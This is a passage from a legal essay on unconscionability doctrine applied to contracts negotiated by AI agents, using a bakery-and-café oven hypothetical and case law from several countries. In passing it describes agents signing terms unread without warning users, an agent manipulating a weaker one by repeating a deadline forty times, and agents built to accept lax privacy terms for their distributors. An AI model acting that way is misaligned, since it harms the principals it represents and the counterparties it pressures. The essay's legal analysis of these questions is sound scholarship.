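An agent can still be unaware of some terms. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The rate page gives a nightly price that includes a mandatory charge but does not mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay is within budget even after reading the whole page. Terms can also change after an agent has read them. *Anumati* (2026) warns that agents may keep using a service under an old version of its policies while their principals' legal exposure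 grows. If the final charge or the new policy is harsh, a claim of surprise looks much like a human customer's.

An agent may also accept terms without reading them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests for this. In one test, a user anxious to secure an apartment has no time to read the lease, and the agent fails if it signs without reviewing the terms or warning the user. In another, the agent fails if it ticks "I have read and agree" without noticing harmful clauses hidden in a software agreement. A court might well find surprise in the second case, because somebody planted the clauses hoping nobody would notice them. The other side did nothing wrong if the terms were clear and the agent simply skipped them.

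The most difficult case is one where the agent reads a clause, accepts it and never mentions it to its user. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a traveler who tells an agent to arrange a trip and spend less than $3,000. The traveler has agreed to a spending limit, but not to each decision that the agent takes within it. The bakery's owner might first hear of the liability clause when the oven breaks down. She would certainly be surprised, but the court in *A & M Produce* also considered how unfair the surprise was, and it gave weight to FMC's failure to draw attention to the terms. Here the café showed its terms to the bakery's agent, and the bakery's own software failed to pass them on, so a court would probably not find the surprise unfair, at least between businesses.

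The bakery could reply that its agent's reading of the terms does not count as its own. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses Deborah DeMott's view that such software is its user's tool and not a legal agent. On that view, the owner does not automatically know what her software has read. This argument would be weaker than it seems, because the test in *Williams* is whether she had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms, and she could have told her software to report unusual clauses.

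Some companies may build such reporting into the purchase. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, logs the terms that an agent accepts and holds riskier choices until a person approves them. The log would be useful in court, because the agent's own record may otherwise be the only evidence of what a seller's page displayed. But a principal who approved a clause on screen could hardly claim later that it was hidden.

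Early drafts of the *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* held that terms people notice could never be substantively unconscionable, because market forces already kept them in check (McCoy, 2025). The drafts drew strong opposition, and McCoy describes the final text as full of internal tensions. The American Law Institute published it in 2024, and Bar Gill (2025), who helped write it, says courts have begun to rely on it.

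If AI agents notice every term, the reasoning in those early drafts would protect nearly every contract they make. But competition improves a bad term only if enough buyers refuse it, and the agents in the bargaining experiments almost never walked away from a deal. An agent may not even report a harsh term if every seller uses it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) observes that consumers base their expectations about contracts on the ones they already have, and a model trained on those contracts may do much the same.

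Machine reading could also affect people who don't use it. Hoffman predicts in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire* that legal standards about what a reasonable consumer would do will come to assume AI assistance. Courts might then be less sympathetic to someone who missed a clause because they read the contract themselves or didn't read it at all.

### Haggling as evidence of a choice

*Unconscionability as a Sword* points out that consumers who notice an offensive clause may have to accept it anyway. If every seller of ovens excludes liability, the bakery, like Graham, has to accept that term even if its agent is excellent.

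If two agents really bargain, however, the record of their negotiation will usually count against a finding of oppression. Most terms courts have refused to enforce come from standard forms. California's legislature declined to adopt section 2-302 in the 1960s partly because it feared that courts would undo contracts the parties had "thoroughly negotiated", according to *Sliding Scales of Justice*, and it passed an equivalent only in 1979. Suppose the café's agent opened at $10,000, the bakery's at $7,000, and they settled at $8,900 after twelve messages. The bakery's agent may never have had much chance of doing better, but the café was willing to negotiate, and the bakery could have bought a similar oven elsewhere for about $8,000 by waiting a month.

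Bargaining power differs from bargaining skill. A party has power if it can do without the deal, as FMC could easily do without Abatti's order. A capability gap is a difference in skill, and the more skilled party may have less power. A café that must clear its premises by Friday has little power, however well its agent haggles. New York courts describe the doctrine more broadly. NYSBA's *The Courts and Contracts* quotes wording that says it should also stop sophisticated parties with "grossly unequal bargaining power" from taking advantage of less sophisticated ones. The bakery could argue that a better agent makes its user more sophisticated, but it would still have to show grossly unequal power.

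Even if the parties negotiated the price, a court can find another term unconscionable, because section 2-302 lets it examine a single clause. If the café's agent could negotiate the price but had no permission to change the liability clause, that clause was as fixed as the terms on the back of FMC's form.

Some haggling is also only for show. The café might tell its agent to start at $8,950, never go below $8,900, and spend forty friendly messages getting there. A court that saw those instructions could conclude that there had been no real negotiation. Even so, a fixed price is not oppressive if the buyer can go elsewhere, as supermarket shoppers usually can.

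It is unclear whether the classic doctrine applies if the café's agent exploited a flaw in the bakery's agent. Tsuruda (2025) describes the doctrine as aimed at very unusual contracts that one party gets by manipulating or circumventing the other's ability to make decisions. It seldom covers ordinary bargaining disadvantages, and Tsuruda criticizes this narrow scope because it excludes most racially discriminatory contracts. Repeating a deadline forty times looks more like circumvention than inferring the bakery's limit from its offers does. But a program made the decisions in this case, and judges developed the doctrine to protect people.

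### Was choosing the agent a meaningful choice?

Even if the bakery's agent was hopelessly outmatched, the café can also answer that the bakery chose it. The bakery could have paid for a better agent, given it a limit of $8,000 or required the owner's approval. A firm that sends its least experienced employee to a negotiation is bound by the result, and under *Williams* a person who signs without full knowledge of the terms ordinarily takes the risk of a one-sided bargain. If a weak agent were an excuse, buyers could also send the cheapest one available, keep the deals they liked and challenge the rest.

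The usual reply is that the bakery could not see what it was choosing. The experiments give this some support, because the models differed in ways a small business owner is unlikely to know about. Even models that Liang and Xu placed in the same baseline tier accepted deals worse than no deal at very different rates. The tier was still informative, since 97.1 percent of all such deals involved a baseline model. Liang and Xu suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the difference, but their two models without it were also the oldest, so they cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

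The fairness ratings in Anthropic's office market suggest that users do not notice afterward that their agent was weak. The ratings are weaker evidence of whether users could have discovered this beforehand, because nobody there had shopped for an agent.

Information about agents is also unlikely to reach everyone equally. Hoffman expects people who are already disadvantaged to fall behind even when the tools are cheap, because they are less likely to know which AI to trust. Pasquale and Carter worry that companies that want personal data will distribute consumer agents that accept lax privacy terms, and that app stores will rank these agents above stricter ones. If the café's software supplier had also supplied the bakery's agent, the café could hardly argue that the bakery chose freely without explaining that connection.

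Otherwise the reply has a weakness, because it explains why the bakery chose badly but not why the café should bear the loss. *Williams* gives the bakery some support, since the court thought a buyer's education relevant even though the store had not caused it. But the store, Walker-Thomas, also knew the buyer's income, which was written on the back of the contract. A café whose agent recognizes that the bakery's model is weak, and bargains accordingly, is closer to Walker-Thomas than a café that doesn't know.

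The café's argument will probably succeed against a business. A firm that buys regularly can run practice negotiations before it trusts an agent with money, and courts already expect businesses to look after themselves. A consumer who uses whatever assistant came with their phone has a better case for saying they had no real choice. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to offer everyone a baseline agent service and to issue credentials so that agents would deal only with others of similar capability. Credentials would help people choose by showing how agents differ in quality, but anyone who ignored them would find it harder to claim they had no real choice.

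## Substantive unconscionability and how one-sided a deal must be

A buyer who had no real choice must normally also prove substantive unconscionability, which requires more than an ordinary bad bargain. Courts describe the standard in strong but vague words. For example, the terms must be "overly harsh" or one-sided enough to shock the conscience.

When a clause shifts a risk to the buyer, as FMC's exclusion of liability for spoiled crops did, a judge asks how heavy the risk is and whether the seller had a good reason to shift it. A price seems easier to judge, because a judge can divide it by the value of what was sold. Judges have held that section 2-302 covers the price like any other clause, which seems to contradict the old rule against weighing the price. That rule still protects ordinary overpricing, and the exceptions involve extreme prices.

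### Three times the price of a freezer

The best-known exception is *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969). The New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, decided the case under section 2-302. In August 1965 a salesman visited two welfare recipients and sold them a home freezer for $900. Credit charges, insurance and sales tax brought the total to $1,234.80. The freezer's retail value was at most about $300, so the cash price was at least about 3 times its value and the full price at least about 4.1 times.

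The judge gave this disparity the greatest weight but warned against turning the law into a "mathematical ratio formula". He also considered the buyers' very limited means, which the sellers had known about. He accepted that a shop selling on credit to risky customers may charge more, but thought no such risk could explain this price. He inferred from the size of the disparity that somebody had knowingly taken advantage of the buyers.

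The judge reduced the price to the $619.88 the buyers had already paid, which was still about twice what the freezer was worth. He evidently thought the seller had received enough, and he did not try to work out a fair price.

Two years earlier, another New York court had handled a similar sale differently. According to LexPlug's *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso*, a case summary for students, a salesman negotiated in Spanish with a couple who spoke only Spanish. The husband said he could not afford a refrigerator-freezer because his job would end in a week. The salesman replied that it would cost them nothing, since they would earn commissions on sales to friends and neighbors. The couple then signed a contract in English that nobody had translated or explained to them. The price was $900 plus a $245.88 credit charge, for an appliance that had cost the company $348.

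By these figures, the price was 2.6 times the seller's cost without credit and 3.3 times with it, but that cost leaves out the shop's rent, wages and profit. If ordinary shops sold the same model for $550, the cash price was only 1.6 times the market price. On appeal, the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Term, agreed in *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso* (1967) that the contract was unconscionable. But it in effect built a fair price up from cost, letting the company recover its net cost, a reasonable profit, and its necessary service and reasonable finance charges.

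### A loan at ten times the usual rate

A California case applied the same reasoning to interest, which is the price of borrowing money. In July 1988 Michael Carboni, a real estate broker, lent Jorge Arrospide $4,000, secured on a house, for three months at 200 percent a year. Over the next four months Carboni lent him more on the same terms, bringing the principal to $99,346. By the trial in March 1990, the debt with interest was nearly $390,000. The trial judge cut the rate to 24 percent, and Carboni appealed.

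The California Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Carboni v. Arrospide* (White, 1991). By Carboni's own testimony, the rate was about ten times the usual rate for similar loans. The court compared this with the freezer and refrigerator cases, where the goods had sold for only three to four times their value.

The ratio depends heavily on which loan one examines. Carboni argued that his original three-month loan was cheap because he charged no fees. By his own account, though, it cost $2,000, while a conventional $4,000 loan would have cost about $600 in fees and interest, plus some paperwork. That is a ratio of about 3.3. The ratio reaches 10 only for the much larger debt that followed, on which fixed fees would have mattered less.

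The usual rate may also not have been a fair benchmark. The house was worth $250,000 and already carried $193,000 of debt, which left $57,000 to secure a loan that grew to more than $99,000. Few lenders would have offered the usual rate on that security. White answered that Carboni had chosen to turn a small loan into a large one, and that nothing about the original deal justified 200 percent interest on the larger sum.

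The table lists these cases and two others that the judges cited. Where a row has a second figure, that figure includes credit charges.

| Case | Price | Comparator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frostifresh* (refrigerator-freezer) | $900; $1,145.88 | Seller's cost, $348 | 2.6; 3.3 |
| *Jones* (freezer) | $900; $1,234.80 | Retail value, about $300 | 3.0; 4.1 |
| *New York v. ITM* (vacuum cleaner) | $749; $920.52 | Seller's cost, $140 | 5.4; 6.6 |
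| *Carboni* (loan) | 200% a year | Usual rate, about 20% | 10 |
| *Hume v. United States* (goods) | Contract price | Highest market value | 35 |

The lowest ratio in the table is 2.6, and it uses the comparator that makes a price look worst. Most of the cases also involved a problem besides the price, such as the deceptive sales scheme in *ITM*. In a New Hampshire case, *American Home Improvement v. MacIver*, the court came closer to condemning a price on its own. The homeowners had agreed to pay $2,568.60 for windows, a door and paint, of which $809.60 was interest and carrying charges and $800 was the salesman's commission. That left $959 for the work and materials, a ratio of 2.7. But the seller had also broken state law by not fully disclosing the credit charges.

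### Why American courts refuse to name a number

The leading modern ruling on price is the California Supreme Court's *De La Torre v. CashCall, Inc.* (2018). CashCall lent $2,600 over 42 months to people with poor credit, at 96 percent annual interest and later 135 percent. With equal monthly payments, a borrower would repay about $9,100 at the lower rate and $12,400 at the higher one. California caps interest on consumer loans below $2,500, so these loans were just large enough to avoid the cap.

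Borrowers sued, and CashCall argued that a court could not condemn a rate the legislature had chosen not to cap. The federal trial judge agreed, because finding these rates unconscionable would have required her to draw a line, which she thought was a matter of economic policy for legislators. The federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court to settle the point, and it disagreed with the trial judge. A finding of unconscionability applies to one rate in one set of circumstances, so a court can make it without fixing a line for other loans, whereas a cap rules out every rate above it for all borrowers. As an example, the court cited a Wisconsin decision that a 294 percent rate was unconscionable on the facts of that case but would not always be.

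The court did not decide whether CashCall's own rates were unconscionable, but it explained how to judge a price. A court can never find a price unconscionable solely because it exceeds cost or fair value, and must also consider the reasons for it. Frequent defaults by borrowers may justify a high rate, but a court should be more suspicious if competition had little effect on the price. The California Supreme Court also acknowledged the opposite view of the scholar Russell Korobkin, who argues that nearly all buyers notice the price, so the market can be trusted to keep it reasonable even when it doesn't keep the fine print reasonable.

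Korobkin's argument should apply well to AI agents, which can compare many sellers' prices in seconds. But it depends on buyers going elsewhere when they notice a high price. There is some reason to doubt that agents will, since several weaker models in the experiments paid more than the retail price they had been told.

The overall success rate of unconscionability claims would be a poor guide to how bad a price must be. Browne and Biksacky (2013), in *Unconscionability and the Contingent Assumptions of Contract Theory*, report that courts had decided fewer than twenty cases under section 2-302 by 1968. They also quote Daniel Ostas's 1992 judgment that such decisions "mix radical rhetoric with conservative actions". Boliek read and catalogued 814 decisions to study how claims fared, and *Sliding Scales of Justice* cites empirical work that found the courts fairly predictable. But an overall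 success rate would include disputes that are not about price. Employment arbitration agreements have driven much of the recent law in California, and an employee who challenges one usually wants to get into court.

### Countries that do use a number

Browne and Biksacky note that Roman law let a party undo a contract when one side's performance was worth more than twice the other's. Section 934 of Austria's General Civil Code still contains a version of this rule. A party that received less than half the value of what it gave can have the contract cancelled, but the other party can prevent this by paying the difference. The party seeking cancellation does not have to prove its own weakness or the other's bad conduct. The rule does not help someone who knew the true value and agreed anyway, and a contract can exclude it where the disadvantaged party is a business.

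German law considers both the ratio of price to value and the parties' conduct. Under section 138 of the Civil Code, a contract is void if one party exploits another's predicament, inexperience, lack of judgment or serious weakness of will to obtain something clearly out of proportion to what it gives. The same section voids contracts that offend good morals, and courts use this broader rule when the party challenging the contract cannot prove exploitation directly. If the price is roughly double the value, courts generally presume that the party who gained acted reprehensibly, and that party must then rebut the presumption. The judge in *Jones* made much the same inference from a price three times the value, but he relied on the facts of that sale rather than a rule.

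Suppose again that ovens like the café's sell for $8,000. The Austrian rule would help the bakery only if it paid more than $16,000, and the German presumption would begin at about the same price. If the café were the victim, it would get relief only if it sold for less than $4,000. The bakery's $8,900 is 1.11 times the market price.

Demotsis promised $2,000 for drachmae she valued at $25, a ratio of eighty to one, which easily exceeds either numerical threshold. The Texas court enforced her promise, yet twenty years later a New York judge refused to enforce a price three times the value received. The outcomes differ in part because of section 2-302 and because the Texas appeal judges never considered her distress. Still, Austrian law makes it much easier than New York law does for a business to know in advance whether its price is safe.

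A fixed ratio is clear, but it protects a seller who charges a desperate customer 1.9 times the market price. It may also apply to a collector who happily pays triple for the last stamp in a set, unless the law makes an exception for such preferences. And it makes the outcome depend entirely on the value of the goods, which courts thought they were bad at judging.

### The sliding scale

Under the sliding scale rule, strong proof of one kind of unfairness makes up for weaker proof of the other. *Sliding Scales of Justice* traces the several steps by which California developed the rule.

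*A & M Produce* introduced the sliding scale in 1982, but only in one direction. The greater the surprise or the inequality of bargaining power, the less harshness a court would tolerate in the terms. The judges did not need this reasoning to decide the case. *Carboni* applied the scale in the other direction and was the first California decision to depend on it. The loan's disclosure form plainly stated the 200 percent rate, so there was no surprise. White found some oppression because the broker's own contract recorded that Arrospide had failed to borrow elsewhere. He added that even if that unfairness was slight, the severity of the rate made up for it.

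In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), an employer required its workers to arbitrate their claims but kept its own right to go to court. The California Supreme Court said that the harsher a contract term is, the less unfairness in the bargaining process is needed to find it unconscionable, and vice versa. Later judges repeated this rule but in practice still looked for seriously harsh terms first.

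That changed in 2019 with *OTO v. Kho*, in which the court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement because of how the employer had obtained it, although its terms were only slightly unfair. The employer had a porter bring Kho the agreement while he was working and expected him to sign at once. The porter could not answer questions, and time spent reading would have reduced Kho's pay. The text was a dense block of legal language in tiny print, and English was not Kho's first language. By signing, he gave up a government procedure that protected employees claiming unpaid wages. The court thought arbitration might have been an acceptable substitute for an employee who chose it freely.

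Justice Chin dissented. He argued that a term that would be acceptable in other circumstances cannot shock the conscience, and he asked how low a "relatively low" degree of unfairness could be. *Sliding Scales of Justice* replies that judges face the same vagueness when they decide whether a term is very harsh. This is fair up to a point, but a judge who sets the threshold for slight unfairness a little too low could overturn a great many ordinary contracts, while the same mistake about extreme harshness would overturn only a few extreme ones.

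The court kept the two-way scale in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan*, its 2026 ruling on the blurred arbitration agreement. The law firm Ogletree reads the ruling as confirming that extreme procedural unfairness can defeat terms that are only minimally unfair. Fuentes had less than five minutes to review the agreement (Axelrad, 2026, *California Supreme Court*), and she later signed two confidentiality agreements that appeared to let only her employer take certain claims to court. According to Ettinger (2026), in *Supreme Court says an illegible contract term might not defeat arbitrability*, Chief Justice Guerrero would have ordered arbitration instead of sending the case back, because she thought Fuentes had forfeited her remaining arguments that the terms were one-sided.

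### Should one kind of unfairness be enough?

*Sliding Scales of Justice* argues that the scale should sometimes slide all the way, so that a sufficiently harsh contract fails even if nothing was wrong with the bargaining. Section 2-302 does not mention procedure, and the cases cited in its official comment are mostly about harsh terms. In one of them, *Campbell Soup Co. v. Wentz*, a farmer had promised to sell carrots for $23 to $30 a ton, and they came to be worth $90. The court objected to the contract as a whole. One clause, for example, barred the farmer from selling elsewhere any carrots that Campbell refused.

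California precedent is against this proposal. Critics mainly worry that judges might substitute their own idea of a fair price for the parties', and that businesses might never know which contracts courts would enforce. Defenders answer that nobody freely agrees to terrible terms, so the terms themselves are evidence that a party was ignorant or had no choice. The judge in *Jones* reasoned this way.

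A terrible price is much weaker evidence of mistreatment when AI agents made the deal than when two people did. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiments accepted contracts worse than no deal even from copies of themselves, so a terrible price may show only that one agent calculated badly. In that case, a court that relied on the price alone would make the café bear the loss from a defect in the bakery's software.

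The *Kho* side of the scale might help the bakery more. Suppose its agent gave in because the café's agent repeated a genuine deadline forty times, having learned that repetition worked. If a court considered that serious procedural unfairness, it might require only modest unfairness in the terms, and a price $900 above market might be enough. But *Kho* concerned an employee who gave up a protective public procedure under pressure from his employer. Extending it to a small markup between two businesses would be a large step, and the dissent's objection would be strongest there.

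### European law and terms that software has haggled over

The European Union takes almost the opposite approach to price. Its 1993 directive on unfair terms generally exempts the price from review as long as the contract states it in plain, intelligible language. The directive covers only contracts between businesses and consumers, and only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Member states may give consumers more protection.

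An American court can examine a negotiated term. In *Carboni*, White called the interest rate a bargained-for term and still refused to enforce it. The directive, by contrast, exempts negotiated terms from its test, so it matters whether negotiation by software counts.

The directive treats a term as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence its substance. A business that claims a term was individually negotiated must prove it. Suppose a consumer's AI agent objects to a clause that limits refunds to 7 days, and the shop's agent extends the period to 10. The shop can argue that the consumer influenced the clause through her software. The log of the exchange would be good evidence, and since the agent's acceptance legally binds her, its bargaining should arguably count as hers too.

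The counterargument is that the directive protects consumers who lack the knowledge and power to change a trader's terms. If the shop's agent may offer only 7 to 10 days, the shop has drafted a range in advance instead of a single number. Thousands of customers would receive terms from the same range, and none of them could change it.

If every software exchange counted as negotiation, a consumer whose weak agent won three extra days on the 7-day clause would lose the directive's protection, even though one who clicked "I agree" would keep it. Shops would also have a reason to let their agents make trivial concessions on every harsh clause. Under a better reading, a clause would count as negotiated only if the consumer's agent had a real chance to change its substance, and the business would have to prove this from its own agent's instructions.

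EU consumer law exempts a price from fairness review only if it is plain and intelligible to an average consumer, who is reasonably informed and attentive. An AI agent could follow a price formula with twelve variables that would baffle its user. Courts can review such a price if they keep the human standard, but the exemption will cover almost every price if they come to judge clarity by what the software can parse.

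### Measured price gaps against the thresholds

Nearly all the gaps researchers have measured between AI agents are far below two to one. In Anthropic's office market, the choice of model changed an item's price by about an eighth. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than a strong one, and weaker sellers accepted 7 to 14 percent less.

The split of the surplus can look much worse than the price. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the seller in Liang and Xu's experiment, with GPT-5.2 buying, the buyer's average share of the surplus rose from 37.9 to 52.3 percent. Those shares imply that the total payment for the high-demand contract of 80 units fell from about $3,740 to $3,430. The seller's profit dropped by 23 percent, but the price dropped by only 8 percent because most of it covered the cost of the goods. Courts compare prices with values, so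 they would consider the 8 percent drop in price.

The deals that were worse than no deal look much the same. A buyer that pays $4,700 for stock it can expect to sell for $4,560 overpays by only 3 percent. In the example with two Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the buyer agreed to pay 55 for goods worth 41.4 to it, or about 1.3 times their value.

The office market produced two wider gaps. The broken bike sold for $38 in one run and $65 in another, and the ruby sold for $35 and $65. Several bidders competed for the ruby when it sold for $65, and one good sale does not establish a market value. If $65 was its real value, the seller with the weaker agent received 54 percent of it, just above the one-half threshold in Austrian law.

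Skill alone seldom produces a price twice the market price, because the buyer's reservation price limits what its agent will pay. Let *m* be the market price and *b* the reservation price. An agent that never exceeds *b* cannot pay more than *b*/*m* times the market price, however badly it bargains. For the bakery, that maximum is 9,000/8,000, or 1.125. Its agent could pay twice the market price only if it broke its limit or if the bakery had set the limit at $16,000 or more.

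Principals sometimes set limits far above the market price. According to his side, Arrospide needed money for his parents' medical bills, and no other lender would help. The buyers in *Jones* may not have known what freezers cost. A principal might also give its agent a budget based on what it can afford, and the agent might treat that budget as the value of the goods. In each case, the high limit makes an extreme price possible, and a more capable opponent is better able to exploit it.

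Using a different benchmark would not change the result much. Rerunning the negotiation with equally capable agents measures the capability gap more directly than a market price does, but the courts in these cases used retail value, cost or the usual rate, and none asked what a better negotiator would have paid. The 8 percent gap in the supply contract already comes from such a rerun.

Small overpayments can still add up to large losses. A firm whose agent makes 5,000 purchases a year at $1,000 each, and overpays by 8 percent every time, loses about $370,000 a year. But courts judge each contract on its own, and no judge would find an 8 percent overpayment unconscionable.

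Clauses other than price may give a stronger agent more opportunity to gain an unfair advantage. The café's agent could accept the market price of $8,000 but negotiate a clause requiring the bakery to pay any claim arising from the oven's past use. If a customer of the café later sues over a fire, the clause could cost the bakery many times what it paid for the oven. Comparing the price with the oven's value on the day of the deal would not reveal this. A judge would have to ask what risks buyers of used ovens normally accept, and why this buyer took on more.

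## Special disadvantage and whether a weaker AI agent creates one

American judges look mainly at the contract and how the parties made it. Judges in Australia, England and Singapore focus more on the condition of the party who wants to escape the contract. They apply equity, a body of rules that the English Court of Chancery developed to prevent unfair results under the common law. Broadly, the claimant must have had a serious weakness, and the other side must have known about it and exploited it.

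A party's weakness has to amount to what Australian judges call a special disadvantage, a condition that seriously impairs its ability to judge its own interests. Being the weaker negotiator has never been enough, so the bakery can't rely only on its real complaint, that the café had a much more capable AI agent.

### The parents who guaranteed an overdraft

Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* recounts the leading Australian case, in which Vincenzo Amadio, a builder who lived lavishly on borrowed money, asked his parents in March 1977 to guarantee his company's overdraft. He told them that they would be risking about $50,000 for about six months, but the document limited neither the amount nor the duration. His parents were 76 and 71, with little formal education and a poor command of written English. The branch manager, Mr. Virgo, brought the papers to their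 home. When the father mentioned the six months, Mr. Virgo corrected him but explained nothing else. The company soon collapsed, and the bank demanded $239,830.85, almost five times what the parents thought they had risked.

In 1983 a majority of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that the bank could not enforce the guarantee. Justice Mason said he used the word "special" to exclude cases where the parties merely differed in bargaining power. Virgo knew the parents were old, had limited English and depended on their son's advice. He also knew the company could not pay its debts, because the bank had been honoring only the checks that kept building supplies coming. Mason found it inconceivable that Virgo had not at least suspected that the parents could not judge the deal for themselves. The bank should have told them the facts and made sure they got independent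 advice.

Justice Deane's version of the test requires the weakness to be "sufficiently evident" to the stronger party to make it unfair to procure, or even to accept, the weaker party's agreement. The stronger party must then prove that the deal was fair, just and reasonable. So a café that only accepts an absurdly generous offer may still have to prove that the deal was fair.

Chief Justice Gibbs would have canceled the guarantee only because the bank had failed to disclose its unusual arrangements with the son, Vincenzo. He saw no exploitation, since the bank had relied on Vincenzo, an experienced businessman, to explain the deal to his parents. A café could likewise argue that it relied on the bakery's AI agent to explain the deal to the owner. Mason answered that Vincenzo badly needed the signatures and that Virgo knew it. A weak AI agent is incompetent, but it normally has no interest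 of its own that would make it disloyal, so the bakery can use only part of Mason's reasoning.

### A gambler and a "predatory state of mind"

Thirty years later, the High Court of Australia was much less sympathetic to the claimant in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), where seven judges unanimously rejected Harry Kakavas's claim. He had lost $20.5 million at baccarat in Crown's Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006, about 1.4 percent of his $1.479 billion turnover. Crown knew that he had received treatment for a gambling problem, and it had offered him rebates on his losses and seats on its corporate jet.

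The judges did not accept that the man's urge to gamble was a special disadvantage. He could stay away from the tables and sometimes did. Over many weeks, while away from the casino and thinking clearly, he repeatedly decided to go back. The judges pointed out that neither side had found a case in which a claimant succeeded after voluntarily indulging a weakness. They also saw little scope for equity to intervene where both sides openly play to win and the game is honest.

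The ruling on knowledge was just as strict. A claimant must prove that the other party had "a predatory state of mind", and indifference to the claimant's interests is not enough. The judges also rejected constructive notice, a rule from property law that treats people as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. They read Mason as meaning only willful ignorance, where someone deliberately ignores the obvious.

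Both parts of this ruling help the café. The bakery's owner was thinking clearly when she handed the negotiation to a weak agent, and the café may never have considered what was bargaining for the bakery. But the casino analogy is imperfect. The judges called gambling a rare, perhaps unique, kind of business because each side sets out to inflict a loss on the other, whereas the sale of an oven can leave both sides better off.

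### Certificates of advice that protected nobody

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd & Ors* (2022) was more favorable to the weaker party. Jeffrey Stubbings was unemployed and had no regular income, but he wanted to buy another house. According to CommBar Matters' *No Money for JAMS*, three lenders advanced $1,059,000 at 10 percent a year to his company, a shell with no assets. Interest came to about $8,800 a month. Stubbings guaranteed the loan with mortgages over three properties, including the new one, and the company defaulted on the third month's interest.

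A law firm arranged the loan for the lenders and dealt with Stubbings only through an intermediary. The High Court of Australia's page on the case describes a lending system that deliberately avoided receiving information about a borrower's personal and financial circumstances. The firm did have two certificates, one of independent legal advice and one of independent financial advice. It had prepared both itself and had referred Stubbings to the lawyer and the accountant who were to sign them.

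An appeal court in Victoria thought the lenders could rely on the certificates, but the High Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the trial judge had been entitled to dismiss the certificates as "window dressing" and that Stubbings did not have to prove actual knowledge. The danger of the loan was obvious to the law firm but not to him, which was enough to establish exploitation.

On this reasoning, a café could not protect itself by building a sales agent that records nothing about the buyer. Having its agent ask the bakery's agent to confirm that "the buyer has taken independent advice" would also give the café little protection, because an AI agent can produce that sentence even if no human has looked at the deal.

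This ruling is hard to reconcile with the one about the casino. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, cite a 2024 decision in which the New South Wales Court of Appeal acknowledged an "evident tension" over how much the stronger party must know. They blame the High Court's fondness for dramatic words like "predation", which hardly describe Virgo's conduct in *Amadio* itself. They think courts should also give relief for what they call transactional neglect, where someone knows enough about the other party's disadvantage but carelessly fails to take reasonable steps to avoid profiting from it.

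### Lord Denning's principle and its rejection

English law once came close to adopting a rule that would have helped the bakery. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), an elderly farmer had mortgaged his farmhouse, his only substantial asset, to support his son's failing company. All three judges in the Court of Appeal released him. Two relied on undue influence, but Lord Denning proposed a much broader principle, inequality of bargaining power, which he thought also explained the rules on duress, undue influence, unconscionable bargains and rescuing ships. Under this principle, courts would help people who agreed to very unfair terms without independent advice when need, ignorance or infirmity had badly weakened their bargaining power. The stronger party need not have knowingly done anything wrong, and might even be "unconscious of the distress he is bringing to the other" (quoted in Stone 2024,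 *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*).

The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected the idea ten years later in *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985). A wife had signed a mortgage over the family home so that the bank would pay off another lender, who was about to repossess it. The terms were ordinary, and the loan gave the couple what they wanted. Lord Scarman doubted that English law needed a general principle against unequal bargaining power. Parliament had already passed statutes to protect consumers and borrowers, and he thought it should decide whether to add further restrictions.

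Stone gives some reasons why inequality alone is a poor ground for relief. Being in the better position isn't wrong in itself, and a party in that position might not use the advantage. The stronger party in a deal may also be the poorer one overall. And nearly every negotiation involves some inequality, so a rule against it would put nearly every contract in doubt.

A narrow doctrine survived in England. Nineteenth-century judges protected sellers who were "poor and ignorant", and a 1970s case updated these words to cover people with lower incomes and less education. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) sets out the stricter test from *Alec Lobb (Garages) Ltd v Total Oil* (1983). One party must have been at a serious disadvantage, the other must have exploited it in a morally culpable way, and the deal must be overreaching and oppressive, not just hard or unwise.

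The claimant in *Alec Lobb*, a garage company that badly needed cash, failed that test. Against its own solicitor's advice, it had leased its site to Total for 51 years in return for £35,000, then taken back a shorter lease that obliged it to buy Total's petrol. The company was the weaker party, but Total had not behaved oppressively.

Singapore's version defines weakness even more narrowly. In *BOM v BOK* (2018), a husband grieving for his mother signed a document that put all his assets in trust for his infant son. The Court of Appeal set it aside. It held that a claimant must show a physical, mental or emotional infirmity serious enough to impair their ability to protect their own interests. The claimant must also show that the other party exploited the infirmity, and that it was or ought to have been evident to that party. If the claimant proves this, the other party must show that the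 deal was fair. A very low price and a lack of independent advice are important evidence for the claimant, but neither is essential.

The Singapore judges considered the Australian test too subjective. Cheong and Zou report that Rick Bigwood disputes this, arguing that Australian courts in practice apply *Amadio* more narrowly than Singapore's own formula. The wording matters a lot for the bakery, because a company can't grieve or fall ill, and a defect in its software isn't anyone's physical, mental or emotional infirmity.

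### Canada drops the requirement of knowledge

The Supreme Court of Canada reached the opposite result in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned about $400 to $600 a week. He wanted to bring a class action to establish that drivers were employees. The standard terms he had accepted on his phone required him to take any dispute to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting the process cost about US$14,500, which was most of his income for a year.

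The majority refused to enforce the clause. It required an inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain that resulted from it. A bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. Heller did not have to prove that Uber knew of his vulnerability or meant to exploit it, because the majority saw the doctrine as a protection for vulnerable people, who need it just as much when the other side is unaware of their vulnerability. Deliberate exploitation can still be strong evidence of inequality.

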